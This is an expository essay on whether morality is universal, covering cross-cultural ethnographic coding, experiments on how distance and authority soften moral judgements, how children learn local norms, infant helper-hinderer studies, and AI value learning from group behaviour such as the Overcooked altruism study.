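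Word counts also cannot distinguish praise from blame. A paragraph stating that helping one's family is good gets the same score as one stating that it is bad. The larger study is therefore evidence that ethnographers discuss these subjects in most parts of the world, but it adds little evidence that people everywhere approve of the behaviour.

The researchers also read some of the paragraphs themselves and found apparent counterexamples. An ethnographer of the !Kung of southern Africa reported that they attached no value to fighting, had no ideal of brave, aggressive masculinity, and saw healers as their heroes. According to one account, the Navajo had a strict duty to repay every debt, but according to another, they felt no moral obligation to reciprocate. Among the Pashtun, adults encouraged children to steal from other houses and from each other, as a sign of self-reliance.

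Alfano and colleagues interpret these cases as competition between cooperative values. That fits the Pashtun, who seem to have admired daring more than they minded the loss of property. It fits the !Kung less well. They may have admired courage outside combat, but the passage about them comes close to describing the indifference that Curry and colleagues said they had never found. The two Navajo accounts suggest that the result can depend on which ethnographer wrote the paragraph.

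### What a positive code can hide

The coding rules made agreement easier to find. A mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" was enough for a positive code, but "loyalty" already implies approval, much as "murder" implies condemnation. The reciprocity category included both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologises, so two societies could demand opposite responses to the same injury and receive the same code. An earlier survey, which Curry and colleagues cite, found that 48 of 80 societies prescribed revenge and 32 did not.

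Ethnographers and indexers also decided what the researchers would see. The archive's definition of "ethics" lists loyalty, courage, respect for parents and the flouting of kinship obligations as examples, so paragraphs chosen under this heading unsurprisingly discuss several of the seven behaviours. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of religious belief in 15 cultures, warns of similar problems in databases of coded ethnographies, including systematically missing information.

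Curry and colleagues reply that ethnographers were not trying to test their theory and recorded moral values somewhat haphazardly, so the figures probably underestimate how common these values are. This is a fair answer for values that ethnographers overlooked, but not for values outside the seven, which the coders were not looking for. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* describes the alternative of deriving the categories from traditional texts instead of choosing them beforehand.

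A positive code also doesn't show how a society ranks the values. David Wong, who also commented on the study, gives an example from ancient China. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi taught that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict. Both philosophers valued family and condemned theft, so they differ only in how much weight they gave each value. The researchers found 18 further passages in which two of the seven values conflicted, and half of these involved a conflict between family and group.

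The researchers accept this limit. They had the impression that some societies put family before group and others did the reverse, and that a duty of revenge was overwhelming in some places but gave way to group solidarity in others. Their theory predicts that people will give most weight to the kinds of cooperation that benefit them most in local conditions. They suggest testing this against factors such as family size, reliance on trade and frequency of war. An essay from ProSocial World gives examples of the expected pattern, such as egalitarian foragers who value sharing and armies that demand loyalty. These examples only illustrate the prediction, and neither text study tested it.

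Finally, the codes do not show who benefits from a rule. The instructions defined respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". A village that forbade theft from neighbours and celebrated raids on everyone else would therefore have received a positive code. Ethnographers have described such places. One wrote that the Bedouin took pride in stealing an enemy's cattle, and another that people on Wogeo, an island off New Guinea, laughed when their young men robbed another village's gardens.

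Curry and colleagues also noticed that societies varied greatly in who could own what, including whether people could own one another. Respect for a slave-owner's property would count as a positive instance of the same value that an abolitionist holds. Loyalty also varies in scope. In another survey they cite, loyalty to the local community was at least moderate in 77 of 83 societies, but loyalty to the wider society was in only 60 of 84.

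The fruit-tree game suggests why moral rules may cover only some people. Each woman benefits from respecting possession because the other can hurt her. If one of them had a spear and risked nothing in a fight, she could take the fruit every time and would gain nothing from the rule. A theory based on mutual benefit should therefore predict that moral rules cover people who are worth cooperating with or dangerous to fight, and are weaker for everyone else. Trade, war and inequality determine who falls into each group, so a rule that solves the same problem everywhere could still leave out different people in different places.

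### Wrongs that do not look like failures to cooperate

Bloom also objected that people moralise much more than cooperation. He wrote that people who are outraged at a man who has sex with a pig are hardly upset that he is a bad cooperator. He added that people everywhere care what happens to the dead, and agreed with Mikhail that hitting someone without permission is a basic wrong. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban pointed to the ban on selling kidneys, which prevents an exchange that could benefit both parties. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* also criticises the theory for neglecting disgust.

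In reply, Curry and colleagues denied that harm is a separate moral category. They argued that people condemn battery because it is uncooperative, but approve of punishment and self-defence, and may be neutral about harm in some conflicts between groups. They proposed that disgust becomes moral when it helps with a cooperative problem, such as protecting other people from infection. They also suggested that sexual rules might protect partnerships or prevent fights over mates. Strategies that evolved for older problems, they added, could misfire when people face new ones such as organ transplants.

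Some of these proposals can be tested. If people moralise disgust only when others are at risk, for example, they should not condemn a hermit who eats something revolting. Other proposals are so flexible that they could explain almost any rule. The researchers suggest, for instance, four possible reasons why Hindus forbid killing cows, which they may see as family, symbols of the group, creatures to whom they owe gratitude, or signs of wealth.

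### Wrongs committed long ago or far away

Ethnographic texts seldom show how people would judge the same act in a different place. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports an experiment on this question. Daniel Fessler and colleagues interviewed 237 adults among the Tsimane, Shuar, Yasawans, Karo Batak and Sursurunga, and in Storozhnitsa and urban California.

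Each participant heard about seven wrongs, in which a man steals a stranger's money, beats his wife without provocation, injures a friend who had hurt him by accident, cheats a stranger in a market, spreads a false rumour about a rival, bribes a witness after starting a fight, or rapes a woman he does not know. Participants rated each act on a five-point scale from extremely bad to extremely good. They then rated it again under three assumptions: that a local authority had called it "not bad", that it had happened long ago, and that it had happened far away in another society.

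On Turiel's view, rules about harm and rights hold everywhere and do not depend on authority, so people should rate a wrong as equally bad whether it is near or distant and whether or not an authority approves of it. According to construal level theory, people think about distant events more abstractly and therefore in more moral terms, so distant wrongs should seem worse. Fessler's group expected distant wrongs to seem less bad, because condemning someone can provoke him and his allies, while the benefits of doing so, such as deterring offenders and earning a good reputation, come mostly from people nearby. The group also expected people to defer to authorities, because authorities often decide the local rules.

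In all seven societies, participants judged the wrongs less severely when they had happened long ago or far away. An authority's approval also made judgements less severe in four societies. In the other three, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

All three changes softened judgements strongly in Storozhnitsa. The effects were much smaller on Yasawa, where only time and place mattered. The Californians were in the middle, although people in liberal democracies often claim that moral rules apply to everyone. This order is approximate because each place had only about 30 to 50 participants. The wrongs most affected by distance also differed between places. Cheating in the market was among the least affected in Storozhnitsa and for the Shuar, but among the most affected for Californians, Yasawans and the Tsimane.

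Neither distance nor authority generally made the acts acceptable in any of the places studied. Participants usually still considered them bad, but less so. The results therefore count against the claim that people apply moral rules equally strongly everywhere, but they do not show that people think the rules stop applying outside their village.

Two features of the experiment may have exaggerated the softening. The researchers always asked about authority, time and place in that order, after the original question, and some participants may have assumed they were expected to answer each new question differently. The analysis also included only acts that a participant had first rated bad or extremely bad, which was about 95 per cent of them. Someone who began at "extremely bad" could only become more lenient, so even careless answers would have made distant wrongs look more acceptable on average.

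Participants might also have reported what people in the other time or place would think. Fessler and colleagues consider this unlikely, because people often believe that morals were stricter in the past, yet past wrongs seemed less bad in every sample. They also argue that if participants had answered this way, every wrong would have seemed less bad to the same degree, which they did not find. The second argument is weaker, because participants may believe that foreigners tolerate wife-beating but not theft. It would have helped to ask participants separately what the foreigners would think.

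### How one disposition produces different verdicts

If the pattern is real, a shared tendency to care less about distant wrongs can lead people in different societies to disagree about the same act. Suppose people in two villages share a rule against theft, and all of them would rate a theft at home 5 for severity and a theft elsewhere 3. A researcher who asked everyone about a theft in the first village would get an average of 5 there and 3 in the second, which looks like a moral disagreement. If she asked each group about a theft in its own village, both would answer 5.

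Authority can have a similar effect. If two communities both tend to defer to local leaders, but one chief excuses wife-beating and the other condemns it, the communities could judge it differently because of what their chiefs said.

This cannot explain all the variation that Fessler and colleagues found, because the societies also differed in how much weight they gave to distance and for which wrongs. The experiment also leaves a question about scope open, because moving an act to another society presumably moved both the offender and the victim. Participants may have cared less because the act was far away or because the victim was a foreigner. An experimenter could separate these explanations by keeping the offence in the participants' own village and changing only whether the victim belonged there.

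## How children acquire a local morality

The Mbuti of central Africa thought it wrong to steal from one another but fine to steal from villagers. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) takes this example from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull. A Mbuti child had to learn what the rule forbade, who had to obey it and whom it protected, mostly from how adults reacted to particular acts. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about how much innate structure a child needs to learn such rules.

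### The argument from the poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky argued that children know more about grammar than they could have learned from what they hear. Mikhail and Susan Dwyer have made a similar argument about morality. Prinz, in *Is Morality Innate?*, sets out the general form of such arguments:

1. Children of a certain age know a rule.
2. By that age they have not had enough evidence to pick out this rule from the many alternatives by general-purpose learning.
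3. Innate structure specific to the subject must therefore have narrowed the alternatives.

Children seem to receive little evidence about morality. Partington and colleagues cite an analysis of conversations between parents and children, which suggests that parents rarely teach moral rules explicitly and mostly just say "no!" or "don't!" when they do. Children also learn whom a rule covers without hearing a list of the people it excludes. Yet they have a subtle understanding of some rules by the age of three, and as adults they make distinctions that hardly anyone has taught them, such as between intended and merely foreseen harm.

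Dwyer's example is Turiel's distinction between moral and conventional rules. Children begin to make it between the ages of two and three, although their parents punish breaches of both kinds of rule and do not explain the difference. Prinz thinks this is the right sort of argument for a nativist to make, but he denies that children have too little evidence to learn the distinction. Parents tend to respond to moral offences by asserting their power and appealing to rights, and to breaches of convention by reasoning and appealing to social order. Other children may tease a child who comes to school in pyjamas, but they get angry with one who starts fights. A child could learn the distinction from these reactions.

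This reply is plausible, but the research Prinz describes covers only children aged three and over. For younger children he relies on his own casual observations at a party, where the parents of four children aged about one and a half got angry when the children hurt each other, but not when they broke rules of etiquette. Dwyer could also object that nobody learns from playground fights that embezzlement is wrong. Prinz answers that adults tell children not to harm others, and that children can apply this to new cases. He challenges nativists to find a moral inference that children reliably make despite having had too little instruction to learn it.

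A child who had grown up without any moral teaching would provide a more direct test. In 1799 a boy of about twelve, later named Victor, came out of a forest in southern France, where he had apparently lived alone. Jean-Marc-Gaspard Itard, the doctor who tried to educate him, once punished him after a good lesson by scattering his books and dragging him towards a dark closet. Victor had always accepted punishments he deserved, but this time he fought back and bit Itard's hand. Itard considered this proof that Victor had a sense of justice. However, Itard had already spent a long time punishing him for stealing, so the boy had already been taught some morality. Prinz adds that even rats can react violently when they expect a reward and get a punishment.

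### How the argument about syntax stands

The argument about grammar has become less persuasive since neural networks began to learn syntax from text without any built-in grammatical rules. But most of these networks were trained on billions of words, while a child hears perhaps 10 to 50 million by age five. For *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) therefore trained small networks on amounts of text closer to what a child hears, and removed the sentences that directly demonstrated the rules they were testing. After 10 million words, transformers, the type of network used in current language models, still preferred grammatical to ungrammatical sentences more often than chance for all four kinds of construction tested.

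The networks did poorly on the classic example. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, English speakers move "will" to the front, even though "can" comes first in the sentence. Children do this consistently by about four and a half, although fewer than one in a thousand sentences adults say to them demonstrate the rule. The transformers trained on 10 million words chose correctly in 56 per cent of these cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and those trained on 100 million words did no better. Yang and colleagues conclude that these rules could be acquired without innate syntax, but that learning as efficiently as children do requires some bias their networks lacked.

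The absence of explicit lessons does not show that a moral rule is innate, either, because a good learner might be able to infer the rule from the evidence children do receive.

### The narrowest rule that fits

The philosopher Shaun Nichols, in *Rational rules* (2021), argues that a good learner could infer a great deal. His main example is the distinction between doing and allowing. A rule against stealing usually forbids a child to steal but does not require her to stop others from stealing. May (2023) writes in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules* that Nichols relies partly on recorded conversations, which suggest that adults often tell children only what the children themselves should or should not do.

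Nichols uses the size principle to explain the child's inference. When two possible rules both fit the examples, and one covers only part of what the other covers, the narrower rule is more probable, other things being equal. In May's illustration, a friend picks a die with between six and ten sides and rolls it twelve times, always getting less than six. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but the six-sided die is (10/6)¹², or about 460, times as likely to do so as the ten-sided one.

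Suppose now that a child knows ten kinds of situation in which toys end up on the floor. In four of them she put the toys there herself, and in the other six she merely left them where someone else had dropped them. A narrow rule would forbid only the four, and a wide rule all ten. If adults object to breaches at random, any particular breach has a 1 in 4 chance of being the one they mention under the narrow rule, but only a 1 in 10 chance under the wide rule. After *n* objections, all to toys that she dropped herself, the evidence favours the narrow rule by

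(1/4)ⁿ ÷ (1/10)ⁿ = 2.5ⁿ to 1.

One objection favours the narrow rule by 2.5 to 1, and four favour it by about 39 to 1. Even if the child first thought the wide rule ten times as likely, four objections would make her about 80 per cent confident in the narrow one. She can learn this way, without being told, that she may leave other people's toys on the floor.

The calculation assumes that adults would object to both kinds of breach if the rule forbade both. If adults don't notice what a child fails to do, their silence is weak evidence that the rule allows it, and a child who understood this should be less confident.

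Nichols applies the same reasoning to intended and foreseen harm. Intended harms are a subset of foreseen harms, so a learner who hears only about intended ones should infer a rule that forbids only those. If he is right, a general statistical principle could produce some of the distinctions that Mikhail attributes to an innate grammar. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues offered the principle in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016) as an alternative both to such a grammar and to theories that attribute these distinctions to emotion.

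In one of their experiments, participants inferred from a single example of someone deliberately causing an outcome that the rule did not forbid merely allowing it. One example is not much evidence, as the toys show. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that people also rely on an overhypothesis, a generalisation about rules themselves. Most of the rules they have learned forbid acts, so they expect a new rule to do the same. An innate bias towards such rules would explain the result equally well, and experiments on adults who already know hundreds of rules can't easily distinguish the two explanations.

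Communities with different rules might be more informative. The Nicaraguan villagers and the Maya participants in the trolley experiments did not distinguish between causing harm and allowing it. If adults there often scold children for letting harm happen, Nichols's theory would explain why the distinction is missing. If they scold children only for causing harm, the theory would wrongly predict that adults make the distinction.

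### Hibbles and Glerks

Partington and colleagues tested the size principle on a different question, whether learners can work out who has to obey a rule. They showed 480 adults an imaginary island with about 100 inhabitants, some called Hibbles and the others Glerks. The same proportion of each group wore a ribbon. In a video, four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, appeared with the words "This is against the rule". Participants then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule.

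The researchers varied the size of the group from which the four offenders came. If the rule applied to everyone and the offenders were a random sample, the chance that all four came from a group making up 20 per cent of the island would be 1 in 625 (0.2⁴). For a group making up 80 per cent, the chance would be 41 per cent (0.8⁴). A rational learner should therefore be much more willing to extend the rule to the other group when the offenders' group is large. The table compares participants with a model learner that initially assigns the two rules equal probability.

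| Offenders' group as a share of the island | Model learner extends the rule | Adults extend the rule | Children extend the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | Not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

The adults' answers changed in the predicted direction, but the adults extended the rule far more often than the model did. Partington and colleagues attribute this to a prior bias towards rules that apply to everyone. Learners need some such bias, because a learner with no expectations who followed the size principle strictly would never generalise beyond the examples.

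However, no single bias fits all the adults' answers. The model would have to start with odds of about 240 to 1 in favour of a rule for everyone to reach the 28 per cent in the first row, but only about 2 to 1 to reach the 48 per cent in the last row. The adults responded to group size, but much more weakly than the formula requires. They may also have extended the rule because the researchers had asked them to work out one of "the island's rules", which sounds like a rule for the whole island.

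The researchers then tested 120 children aged five to eight. Seven- and eight-year-olds applied the rule to everyone, including a visitor to the island, in 24 per cent of usable trials when the offenders' group was small and 55 per cent when it was large. Five- and six-year-olds did so in 62 and 58 per cent of usable trials, so group size made little difference. But the younger children were somewhat sensitive to group size when they described the rule in their own words. The evidence for older children is only moderately strong, because the researchers had to exclude about a fifth of the trials, in which children had not applied the rule even to another member of the offenders' group.

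The younger children's judgements are a problem for Nichols's reply to the nativists. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about distinctions that children make by three or four, but in this experiment only children of seven or older clearly used the size principle. The younger children's difficulty may not have been with statistical inference, since children of three and four make similar inferences about what other people like. Perhaps younger children need more reason to think that a difference between groups matters. The experiment also did not test how children learn the distinction between doing and allowing, or how they learn whom a rule protects, as in the Mbuti rule about theft.

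The results are better evidence against another nativist idea, that people automatically assume each group has its own rules. In earlier experiments by Steven Roberts and colleagues, children heard that Hibbles ate one kind of berry and Glerks another, and most said it was not okay for a Glerk to eat the Hibbles' berries. Partington's younger participants instead extended one group's rule to the other. The studies gave children different evidence, because "Hibbles eat red berries" describes a whole group, while in the video particular individuals were condemned. But if children can infer narrow rules when the evidence supports them, they do not need a tribal instinct to acquire a rule like the Mbuti's.

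### Where learning from examples falls short

May agrees that statistical learning plays a role, but he points out that people often wrong one another by omission or as a side effect, for example by leaving debts unpaid or dishes unwashed, or by forgetting birthdays. Children can still learn wide rules against such conduct under the size principle, because one clear example of a blameworthy omission excludes the narrow rule. But a theory of moral learning should explain how children come across these examples and when they generalise from them.

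Adults also change their minds about morality without anyone teaching them a new rule. Polls show that attitudes to homosexuality changed among Americans of many ages, ethnic groups and religious denominations, so the change did not come only from parents teaching their children differently. May suggests that many people already loved a child or friend who later came out as gay, and could not reconcile that love with condemning other gay people. People who reason this way are trying to be consistent, which does not depend on counting examples. Nichols's theory therefore explains how children acquire the rules around them better than it explains why those rules change.

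Learners also have to decide whether a moral rule holds everywhere or only locally. *Rational learners and metaethics*, by Ayars and Nichols, reports experiments indicating that people use consensus as evidence about this. Nichols compares this to a child in Australia who learns that July is a winter month, then sees films in which it is a summer month, and can explain the disagreement by concluding that the season depends on the hemisphere. Similarly, a child who finds that people agree about stealing but disagree about marrying cousins may conclude that only the rule about stealing is universal. This could explain why participants in the studies of ordinary relativism were more likely to say that only one side could be right about robbery than about abortion. It also means that a child who has met only people from her own village may take all its rules to be universal.

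### Sharing in eight societies

Imaginary islands can show what learners are able to infer, but not how children adopt the norms of real communities. House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020), in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, studied this in eight diverse societies, using behaviour such as sharing at a cost to oneself. Adults' behaviour was related to what other members of their society judged to be right. The researchers also told children about new norms, and children's responsiveness to this information developed similarly in all eight societies. Children became responsive to norms in middle childhood, roughly between the ages of six and twelve, which is also when differences in prosocial behaviour between societies developed.

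The same development can make children in different places behave less alike as they grow up. Suppose that without any influence from norms, children everywhere would share 30 per cent of the time. In one village adults think people should share 80 per cent of the time, and in another 20 per cent. Let *w* be the weight that children give to the local norm, which increases with age at the same rate in both villages:

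sharing = (1 − *w*) × 30% + *w* × local norm.

At age four, when *w* might be 0.1, children would share 35 per cent of the time in the first village and 29 per cent in the second. At twelve, when *w* might be 0.8, the figures would be 70 and 22 per cent. The gap would have grown from 6 to 48 percentage points, even though the children in both villages had developed in the same way. An observer who saw only the twelve-year-olds might conclude that children in the two villages had different moral natures.

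Adult standards of sharing differ between societies. Prinz describes experiments with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Western players offer 45 per cent on average. Among the Machiguenga of Peru, who farm small family plots and depend little on people outside the family, the average offer was 26 per cent and the most common was 15 per cent.

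House's findings support the idea that children use a shared ability to learn different norms. Children's responses to new norms are the most persuasive evidence, because they could not simply have been repeating a habit. The link between adults' behaviour and their society's judgements is harder to interpret, since people may come to consider something right because everyone does it. The similar development across societies does not show that the ability is innate, since adults everywhere correct children.

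A related study, *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020), examined whether 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies would punish selfishness when they were not its victims. The children began to punish in middle childhood, and this behaviour also developed similarly across societies.

### Babies, helpers and hinderers

School-age children have had years to learn, so nativists have looked for moral evaluation in babies. In the best-known experiment, published by Kiley Hamlin and colleagues in 2007, babies of six to ten months watched a red circle with eyes try twice to climb a hill and fail. On the third attempt, either a yellow triangle pushed it to the top or a blue square pushed it to the bottom. When the researchers offered them both shapes, the babies were more likely to reach for the triangle, the "helper". Hamlin's group interpreted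 this as an early form of social evaluation.

Heyes (2019), in *Is morality a gadget?*, describes two problems with this evidence. First, babies saw the helper together with an attractive bouncing movement at the top of the hill, and the hinderer together with a collision at the bottom, so they could have been responding to the movements. Second, by 2018, only 37 per cent of the experiments by other researchers had found a preference for helpers.

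ManyBabies4, a collaboration between laboratories that includes Hamlin, then repeated the hill experiment with more than 1,000 babies at 37 laboratories, using video instead of a live puppet show. About half of the babies in the analysis chose the helper, as expected by chance. The resulting paper, *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, concludes that the preference is weaker or develops later than earlier studies suggested, or does not exist.

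This is strong evidence against the original finding, because the researchers all followed the same procedure and tested far more babies than any single laboratory could. It does not directly refute experiments with other scenes, such as the one Curtin and colleagues cite, in which babies preferred a puppet that had tried and failed to help. But those experiments now need large replications too.

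Even a reliable preference for helpers would not show that the preference is innate. By six months, a baby has had people lift, feed and comfort her every day, and could have learned that helpful movements tend to come before pleasant experiences. Heyes criticises psychologists for treating early behaviour as innate without considering what babies might already have learned. Liking a helper is also not a moral judgement on Prinz's account. He holds that someone has a moral attitude towards an act only if she is disposed to blame others for it and to feel guilt or shame if she does it herself. The hill experiment tested neither disposition.

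Heyes makes a similar criticism of the claim that humans are born sharing other people's distress. Newborns cry when they hear crying, but Heyes infers that they learn to associate crying with distress by hearing themselves. They cry more at a recording of their own cries than at those of another newborn, and less at the cries of a six-month-old. In an experiment with adults, 16 trials pairing people's own smiles with someone else's grimaces, or the reverse, were enough to alter their automatic reactions to those expressions. This shows that experience can easily change these reactions, but not whether they were innate.

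### Three accounts of what children inherit

These findings bear on three accounts of moral development, which make different claims about what is innate.

| Account | What children inherit | What they have to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Innate moral content | Some moral principles or evaluations | Local exceptions and applications |
| An innate system for norms | Mechanisms that detect rules and motivate people to follow and enforce them | Most or all of the rules |
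| No specifically moral inheritance | General learning abilities, emotions and sociability | The rules, and perhaps morality itself |

The account based on innate content has lost much of its support from infant research. Nichols has also shown that learners might acquire some finer moral distinctions without innate content, although his experiments do not show that young children learn them this way. Universal rules would also be evidence for innate content, but Prinz argues that the usual examples are weak. He cites a survey in which only 44 per cent of cultures had explicit taboos on incest within the immediate family, and suggests that people may not need a moral rule against something they naturally avoid. This figure seems to conflict with the claim that almost all societies prohibit incest, perhaps because ethnographers counted unspoken avoidance as a prohibition in some surveys but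 not in others.

Sripada and Stich infer an innate system for norms from several facts, which Kelly and Stich (2008) describe in *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality*. All societies have norms, the norms differ greatly, and normal children everywhere know some of them by the age of three to five. Children also acquire the norms of the group they grow up in, whatever their biological ancestry. A mechanism that absorbed local rules would produce this pattern. On Sripada and Stich's account, the mechanism works automatically, so a child can't switch it off, though it may gradually stop working from late adolescence. If it does, later changes of mind, such as those about homosexuality, must depend on something else.

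House's results fit this account, since children in different societies responded to norms in similar ways but learned different behaviour. However, Prinz can explain the same results without a special system. He compares starlings with pigeons. Starlings are not born knowing particular songs, but they evolved an ability to learn songs. Pigeons can learn to play a toy piano, but only because they can learn almost anything that earns them a reward. Sripada and Stich think children learn norms as starlings learn songs, while Prinz thinks general abilities are enough.

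In Prinz's view, parents everywhere punish children, and children come to associate certain acts with bad feelings. These feelings develop into guilt about their own conduct and anger at other people's. Unlike the size principle, this could explain why children want to follow rules and don't merely know them. It is less clear that punishment explains anger on behalf of strangers, since Sripada and Stich noted that adults seldom teach it. Prinz can reply that children see adults get angry and have plenty of time to learn from this, because the children in the study of 603 started punishing others late.

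If brain damage took away someone's ability to learn or apply norms but left other abilities intact, that might be evidence of a special system. The known cases are less clear. Psychopaths have trouble distinguishing moral from conventional rules, but they also feel less fear and sadness than other people. One patient could no longer detect people who cheated in social exchanges, although he could still reason about safety rules. Prinz points out that the patient's injury was large and had damaged his understanding of social situations in general.

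Heyes considers it an open question how much of morality children inherit through culture. She distinguishes between learning *from* other people, which passes on something they know, and learning *about* them, which does not. In West Africa, children learn from adults how to process bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. If each child had to find a safe method by trial and error, most would die first. A child who discovers that people hit back when she hits them has learned about people, much as she learns about hot stoves. If she picks up her mother's disgust at a forbidden food, she has learned a value from her mother, even if her mother never meant to teach it. Values passed on this way can change over generations and become better suited to local conditions without any genetic change.

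Laboratory experiments can show that children are able to learn a rule in one of these ways, but not that they usually do. Heyes therefore wants researchers to observe what children see and hear in everyday life. These observations would also help test Sripada and Stich's account against Prinz's. If children learned moral rules much faster than other lessons that were equally frequent and emotional, that would favour a special system for norms. If they learned both at the same rate, there would be little reason to suppose one exists.

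## Machines that infer a group's values from its choices

Children work out much of their local morality from how the people around them behave. Some AI researchers want machines to do the same, because a set of values that suits people in one society may not suit people in another. In this approach, called value learning, an AI system infers what people value from their behaviour, words or judgements, and then acts accordingly. Sotala, in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, notes that nobody has a satisfactory definition of human values for such a system to aim at. He argues that defining them as preferences is not enough, and proposes that values are mental representations that encode how rewarding the brain expects things to be.

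One proposal is to build in the part of morality that is stable across humanity and let the machine learn the rest from each group. This requires a way to tell the two parts apart.

### Inferring a goal from behaviour

In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers give an agent a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation, and the agent learns by trial and error how to get as much reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program instead observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour a sensible choice.

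Suppose a woman walks past one bakery every morning to buy bread at another. A program that copied her would learn only her route, but one that inferred how much she values the second bakery's bread could predict what she would do if her usual street were closed.

### Sharing onions in a cooking game

In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a program could learn a group's altruism in this way. They recorded 300 American adults, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino, playing a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. They expected the Latino participants to be more altruistic because earlier studies had described Latinos in the United States as more collectivist.

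Each participant controlled a chef, who had 60 seconds to make as many onion soups as possible. The chef in the left-hand kitchen had onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right had to walk much further for them. The left-hand chef could help by putting an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this took time away from making soup. Participants did not know that the other player was always a computer program. When the program played on the right, its chef called for help each time it passed the bridge empty-handed.

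In the first round, with participants on the left, Latinos shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered and Whites shared 0.14. This gap is about 0.4 standard deviations, so the groups overlapped a great deal. Participants then played a round on the right, where the program helped half of them, and returned to the left for a last round. Those who had received help now shared about twice as much as before, while the others hardly changed. A minute of help therefore made at least as much difference as group membership, and the gap between the groups was no longer statistically significant in the last round.

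Culture may not explain all of the original gap either. Women made up 52 per cent of the Latino sample but 78 per cent of the White sample, and the researchers report that gender and political views also influenced how participants played.

### What the program learned and what the designers chose

The program learned from 2,958 short stretches of first-round play. Each began when a participant picked up an onion and ended when she put it in her own pot or on the bridge. In 476 cases, she put it on the bridge. The program started with a guess at the reward function and trained an agent to maximise that reward. It then compared how often the agent and the human players were in each state of the game, adjusted the reward function to reduce the difference, and repeated the process.

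Oliveira and colleagues trained a separate reward function for each of the two groups. The value placed on the other player having an onion was 0.27 for Latino participants and 0.08 for White participants. For comparison, it was 0 for an agent trained only on onions that players kept and 1 for an agent trained only on onions they shared. In all six new kitchen layouts that the researchers tried, the reward function learned from Latino participants favoured sharing more than the one learned from White participants.

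In a different task, an agent with 5 units of money has a poorer partner with 2. At each step both pay expenses, and the agent either keeps its money or donates one unit. The agent's income averages about 1.25 units per step, barely more than its average expenses of 1.2, so it can't afford to be very generous. It receives a reward of 1 for having money, a penalty of 1 for running out, and a reward of 0.27 or 0.08 when its partner has money, depending on which group's value it uses. The agent with the Latino group's value donated more often.

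| Part of the system | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The two groups | The researchers, using participants' descriptions of themselves |
| The features of the game that could affect the reward | The researchers, who chose them because they were useful for playing |
| The reward attached to those features | Learned from each group |
| The link between having an onion and having money | The researchers, by hand |
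| The penalty for running out of money | The researchers |

The program thus learned weights for features that the researchers had chosen. Once they had equated onions with money, the result of the donation task was almost guaranteed, because an agent that gets more reward when its partner has money gains more by giving.

No humans played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the Latino participants would have given more than the White ones. Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing this, and mention a reason for doubt. Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when the experimenter presented it in terms of a local tradition of gift-giving. A program that recorded only who had the money could not distinguish the two versions.

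Rajesh Rao, one of the researchers, suggested in a University of Washington announcement (2025) that a company could use this approach to teach a model a culture's values before deploying it there. The experiment is some evidence that a program can learn a difference between groups. However, it did not test the idea of building in moral universals, because none of the fixed parts came from research on them.

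### Individuals, groups and humanity

Oliveira's program learned one reward function for each group, which hides differences between the group's members. A hierarchical Bayesian model can estimate the values of individuals and of their group at the same time. It is Bayesian because it starts with estimates and revises them as evidence comes in, and hierarchical because its starting estimates for each person come from what it has inferred about the group.

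In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) developed such a model to explain how children learn whose interests count and by how much. It has six principles: concern for oneself, for relatives, for one's own group, for everyone, for people with whom one exchanges favours, and for a wider community of cooperative people. Suppose a woman gives relatives a weight of 0.3, her group 0.2 and everyone 0.1. Adding these weights, a cousin in her group counts for 0.6 and a foreign stranger for 0.1. Someone who has watched her help one cousin can therefore predict how she would treat another.

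The model assumes that each person's weights vary around a group average. A child who has observed nine villagers can therefore make a reasonable first guess about the tenth. In a simulation of 20 people in two groups, a learner who mostly saw its own relatives and group quickly worked out their weights, but remained very uncertain about the other group's.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest machines could learn values in a similar way. They treat the inclination to give some weight to other people's welfare as part of a universal core, and the sizes of the weights as something to learn. If designers build in too little, the machine will learn slowly and cope badly with new people and situations, but if they build in too much, it may be unable to represent the moralities people actually have.

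Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, applied a version of the model to answers from the Moral Machine website. They described the characters in each accident by 18 features, such as being old or being a doctor, and estimated how much weight each visitor gave each feature. The model was fitted to each person's first eight decisions and tested on the next five. Its predictions improved as the researchers increased the sample from 4 to 128 people, although it had no more data about each person. A model that treated everyone separately did not improve.

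This shows that one person's answers can help predict another's, but not that culture matters, because the researchers drew each sample from all the site's visitors and treated it as a single group.

### A statistical meaning for "stable"

The model could have a third level, at which the averages of different groups vary around an average for humanity:

group average = human average + group deviation

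person's weight = group average + personal deviation

Let *t* be the standard deviation of the group deviations, and *s* that of the personal deviations. A weight is statistically stable across humanity if *t* is small, and local if *t* is large. People within each group may still disagree about a stable weight, because *s* can be large even when *t* is small.

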